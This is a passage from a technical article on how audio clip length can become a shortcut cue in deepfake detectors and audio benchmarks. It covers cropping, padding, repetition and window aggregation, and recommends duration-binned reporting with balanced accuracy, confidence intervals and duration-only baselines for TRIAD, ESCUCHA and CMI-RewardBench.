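A fixed window removes all differences in length only if every clip is long enough to fill it. The five-second window that Du and colleagues used for AI music met this condition. In the ASVspoof 5 development set, where most clips last 3 to 10 seconds, about 43% would be too short for the six-second window that Martín-Doñas and colleagues used. Almost all the clips would fill a three-second window, apart from some by one spoofing system, but a window that short would keep only a quarter of an average training clip.

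Shahriar's own detector shows how a fixed window can leave a cue to clip length. Shahriar trains it on random four-second segments from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, and pads shorter clips. By Shahriar's figures, the bona fide clips average 3.8 seconds (20.8 hours in 19,963 clips) and the spoofed clips average 5.2 seconds (17.2 hours in 11,816 clips). Padding is therefore probably more common among the bona fide clips, and the detector could learn to treat it as a sign of human speech. Shahriar reports an EER of 4.81% on this collection, and a test without padding would show whether the cue contributed to it.

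The position of the window matters too. A window at the start keeps any leading silence. A random crop makes the silence unreliable, but does not hide length completely, because a crop from a short clip is more likely to include an edge. Suppose a detector receives random two-second crops, and the first 0.3 seconds of every recording contain a click from the microphone. The chance that a crop includes part of the click is

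0.3 / (*L* − 2)

where *L* is the clip's length in seconds. That is 30% for a three-second clip and about 4% for a ten-second one, so a click suggests a short clip. Removing the same amount from both ends of every clip before cropping would solve this problem.

A central crop avoids the edges if the clip is long enough, and gives the same result every time, which is convenient for testing. But it always discards the beginning and end, and the middle of a short piece may differ in content from the middle of a long one. Random crops can expose a model to different parts of a long recording during training, so less evidence is lost.

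Clip length can still affect results if a detector examines several fixed-length windows per clip and combines the results, because longer clips have more windows. Suppose the detector calls a clip fake if any window looks fake, and each window of human speech has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With one window, the clip's false alarm rate is 5%. With ten independent windows, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Using the same number of windows for every clip prevents this difference.

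Cropping can also make the label wrong. Any excerpt of a fully synthetic recording is still synthetic, but an excerpt from an audio question answering test may not contain the answer, and an excerpt of partly fake speech may contain only real speech. If one second in the exact middle of a six-second recording is fake, a random two-second crop misses it entirely a quarter of the time. If the first second is fake, the crop misses it entirely three quarters of the time. The designer therefore needs labels for each segment, or a window long enough to include the relevant evidence.

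### Repeating short clips

Repeating a short clip until it fills the window discards no audio and avoids the long run of zeros that makes padding easy to recognise. But the repetition reveals the clip's length. A 2.5-second clip in a ten-second window plays four times, with three joins. A model that compares distant moments of its input can detect the 2.5-second period, and one that processes only short stretches may detect the joins.

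This is harmless if repetition is equally common in both classes. If it isn't, the designer can give human and generated clips the same pattern of repetition during training by cropping each clip to a random length, drawn from the same range for both classes, and then repeating it. The range cannot extend beyond the lengths available in both classes, so this method still loses evidence from the longer class.

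### Matching lengths when making the data

The designer loses less if the clips have matching lengths from the start. For generated music, as in FakeMusicCaps, this may require only a setting in the generator. Speech is harder to match because its length depends on the words and the speaking rate. Stretching it to fit, as Salvi and colleagues did, changes how it sounds.

PartialSpoof is a collection of partly fake speech, made by replacing segments of human speech with synthetic ones, or the reverse. If the replacement is as long as the original, the recording keeps its length and most of its other properties. The main remaining cue is the join at each end of the new segment, since an untouched human recording has no joins. A useful control would be human recordings with some segments replaced by other human speech from the same speaker. A detector that labels these recordings fake is responding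 to the editing rather than the synthesis.

### Scores by duration in TRIAD

A designer who keeps clips at their natural lengths can report results for each duration bin. *TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 327 questions, each with a text, an image and an audio clip. Answering a question is meant to require all three. The table shows accuracy for four of the models and for people, as well as accuracy on the whole benchmark without the audio.

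| | Under 5 s | 5–10 s | Over 10 s | All questions | All questions, no audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.1% | 88.7% | 88.4% | 89.2% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.2% | 82.0% | 81.9% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 76.0% | 75.2% | 76.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5% | 72.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Humans | 95.4% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 68.3% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that clip length does not explain why the benchmark is difficult. The scores support this, since none of the eight models in their table lost more than three points between the shortest and longest clips. But the table omits confidence intervals and the number of questions per bin. If the questions were evenly divided, each bin would have 109, and the standard error of Gemini 3 Pro's 1.7-point drop would be about 4.2 points. The true drop could then be as large as ten points. The uncertainty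 is even greater because many questions share a clip or a scene. Kang and colleagues account for this in their main results by resampling whole groups of related questions, and the same method would work for the duration bins.

The last column suggests another reason for the flat scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well without the audio, while people scored 27 points lower. If these models make little use of the audio, the length of a clip can hardly affect their scores.

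### Why a flat score does not rule out a length shortcut

A model can be equally accurate on short and long clips even if it relies entirely on length. Suppose a dataset has 500 short clips, 80% of them negative, and 500 long clips, 80% of them positive. A model that calls every short clip negative and every long clip positive would be right on 80% of each group. A model that ignores length and judges clips by their sound with 80% accuracy in each group would have the same scores.

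Separate accuracies for each label tell the two models apart. Among the short clips, the length rule is right on all the negatives and none of the positives, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The model that listens can be right on 80% of each. A table of results by duration therefore needs more than one score per bin. This is how it might look for a third model, which uses both length and sound:

| | Short clips | Long clips |
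|---|---|---|
| Number of clips | 500 | 500 |
| Share positive | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always giving the bin's more common label | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a duration-only classifier | 80% | 80% |
| Model's accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 83% (80% to 86%) | 83% (80% to 86%) |
| Model's balanced accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 65% (60% to 70%) | 65% (60% to 70%) |

In this example, the model is right on 95% of clips with the more common label in each bin and 35% of clips with the other. Its overall accuracy is 83%, barely better than the length rule's. The balanced accuracy shows that the model gets some information from the sound, though much less than 83% suggests.

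The third and fourth rows are identical here because the duration-only classifier distinguishes only "short" from "long" clips. With real data, it should receive exact durations and learn from the training set, so its accuracy could be above or below the majority rate.

For detectors that produce scores, an EER calculated separately for each bin uses a different threshold each time, which can hide a detector's tendency to rate all long clips as more likely to be human. Reporting misses and false alarms in every bin at one common threshold reveals that tendency. Another check is to compare the AUC on the whole dataset with the AUC within each bin. In the example, the length rule has an AUC of 0.8 on the whole dataset but 0.5 within each bin, because it cannot rank clips in the same length category. A large gap suggests that a detector's overall result depends on length or on something that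 varies with it.

### Clip counts in ESCUCHA

*ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions about Spanish speech, each with 6.7 seconds to 85 minutes of audio. It reports how many questions fall into each duration bin, but breaks scores down by type of question and type of speech instead of length. The counts are enough to calculate how precise a score in each bin could be. The last column shows this precision, assuming independent questions and an accuracy of 50%, which is close to that of most audio models tested.

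| Audio per question | Questions | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 s | 123 | ±8.8 points |
| 30 s to 2 min | 440 | ±4.7 points |
| 2 to 10 min | 187 | ±7.2 points |
| 10 to 30 min | 127 | ±8.7 points |
| Over 30 min | 123 | ±8.8 points |

A model's scores on the shortest and longest bins would have to differ by about 12 points before chance became unlikely to explain the gap. The bins may also contain different mixes of question types. About a quarter of the questions compare two recordings, and López and colleagues add the lengths together, so a question about two 20-second clips counts as a 40-second question. Another 100 items have no answer options and test whether a model follows a spoken instruction. If either type is concentrated in one bin, a difference in scores could reflect the task instead of the length.

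Scores by duration bin would be particularly useful for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A size limit forced López and colleagues to leave out the largest files when testing it, which they acknowledge biases its score of 52.8% towards shorter items. Comparing models within each bin, on questions they all received, would be fairer. Each bin should also include a score without audio, because a text-only model answered 41.0% of the whole benchmark correctly and may do better at some lengths than at others.

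### Pairs of clips in CMI-RewardBench

The length of a single clip is the wrong basis for the bins when a benchmark asks a model to choose between two clips. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two pieces of generated music people prefer. Part of the benchmark is a test set of 500 pairs from a larger collection, CMI-Pref. The 6,458 generated clips in the whole collection, which also includes training data, have a mean length of 69.4 seconds and a median of 30.0 seconds. Three bars of the paper's histogram contain 4,767 clips, or 74%. Ma and colleagues attribute such peaks to the fixed output lengths of different generators, and note that many earlier systems mainly produced short clips.

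This could make length a cue. If newer generators produce both longer and better music, a program that always chose the longer clip would often agree with the listeners. Its score, counting pairs of equal length as half right, is the duration-only baseline for this task. Ma and colleagues' best model agreed with the listeners' judgements of musical quality on 78.2% of the 500 test pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro on 65.8%. Those scores would be weaker evidence that the models can judge musical quality if the duration-only baseline were 65% rather than 50%.

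The listeners usually did not hear all of a long clip. They spent a median of 13.5 seconds on each clip, including replays, and their listening time correlated only weakly with clip length (0.28). Cropping the clips might therefore remove less of the evidence behind the labels than their full lengths suggest, although some listeners may have skipped to later passages.

The natural way to bin results for this task is by the difference in length between the two clips, such as none, up to 30 seconds, and more than 30 seconds. Pairs with clips of equal length are the most informative, because a model cannot use length to choose between them. If a model does much better on pairs with clips of unequal length, the next step is to crop both clips to the same length and see whether its choices change.
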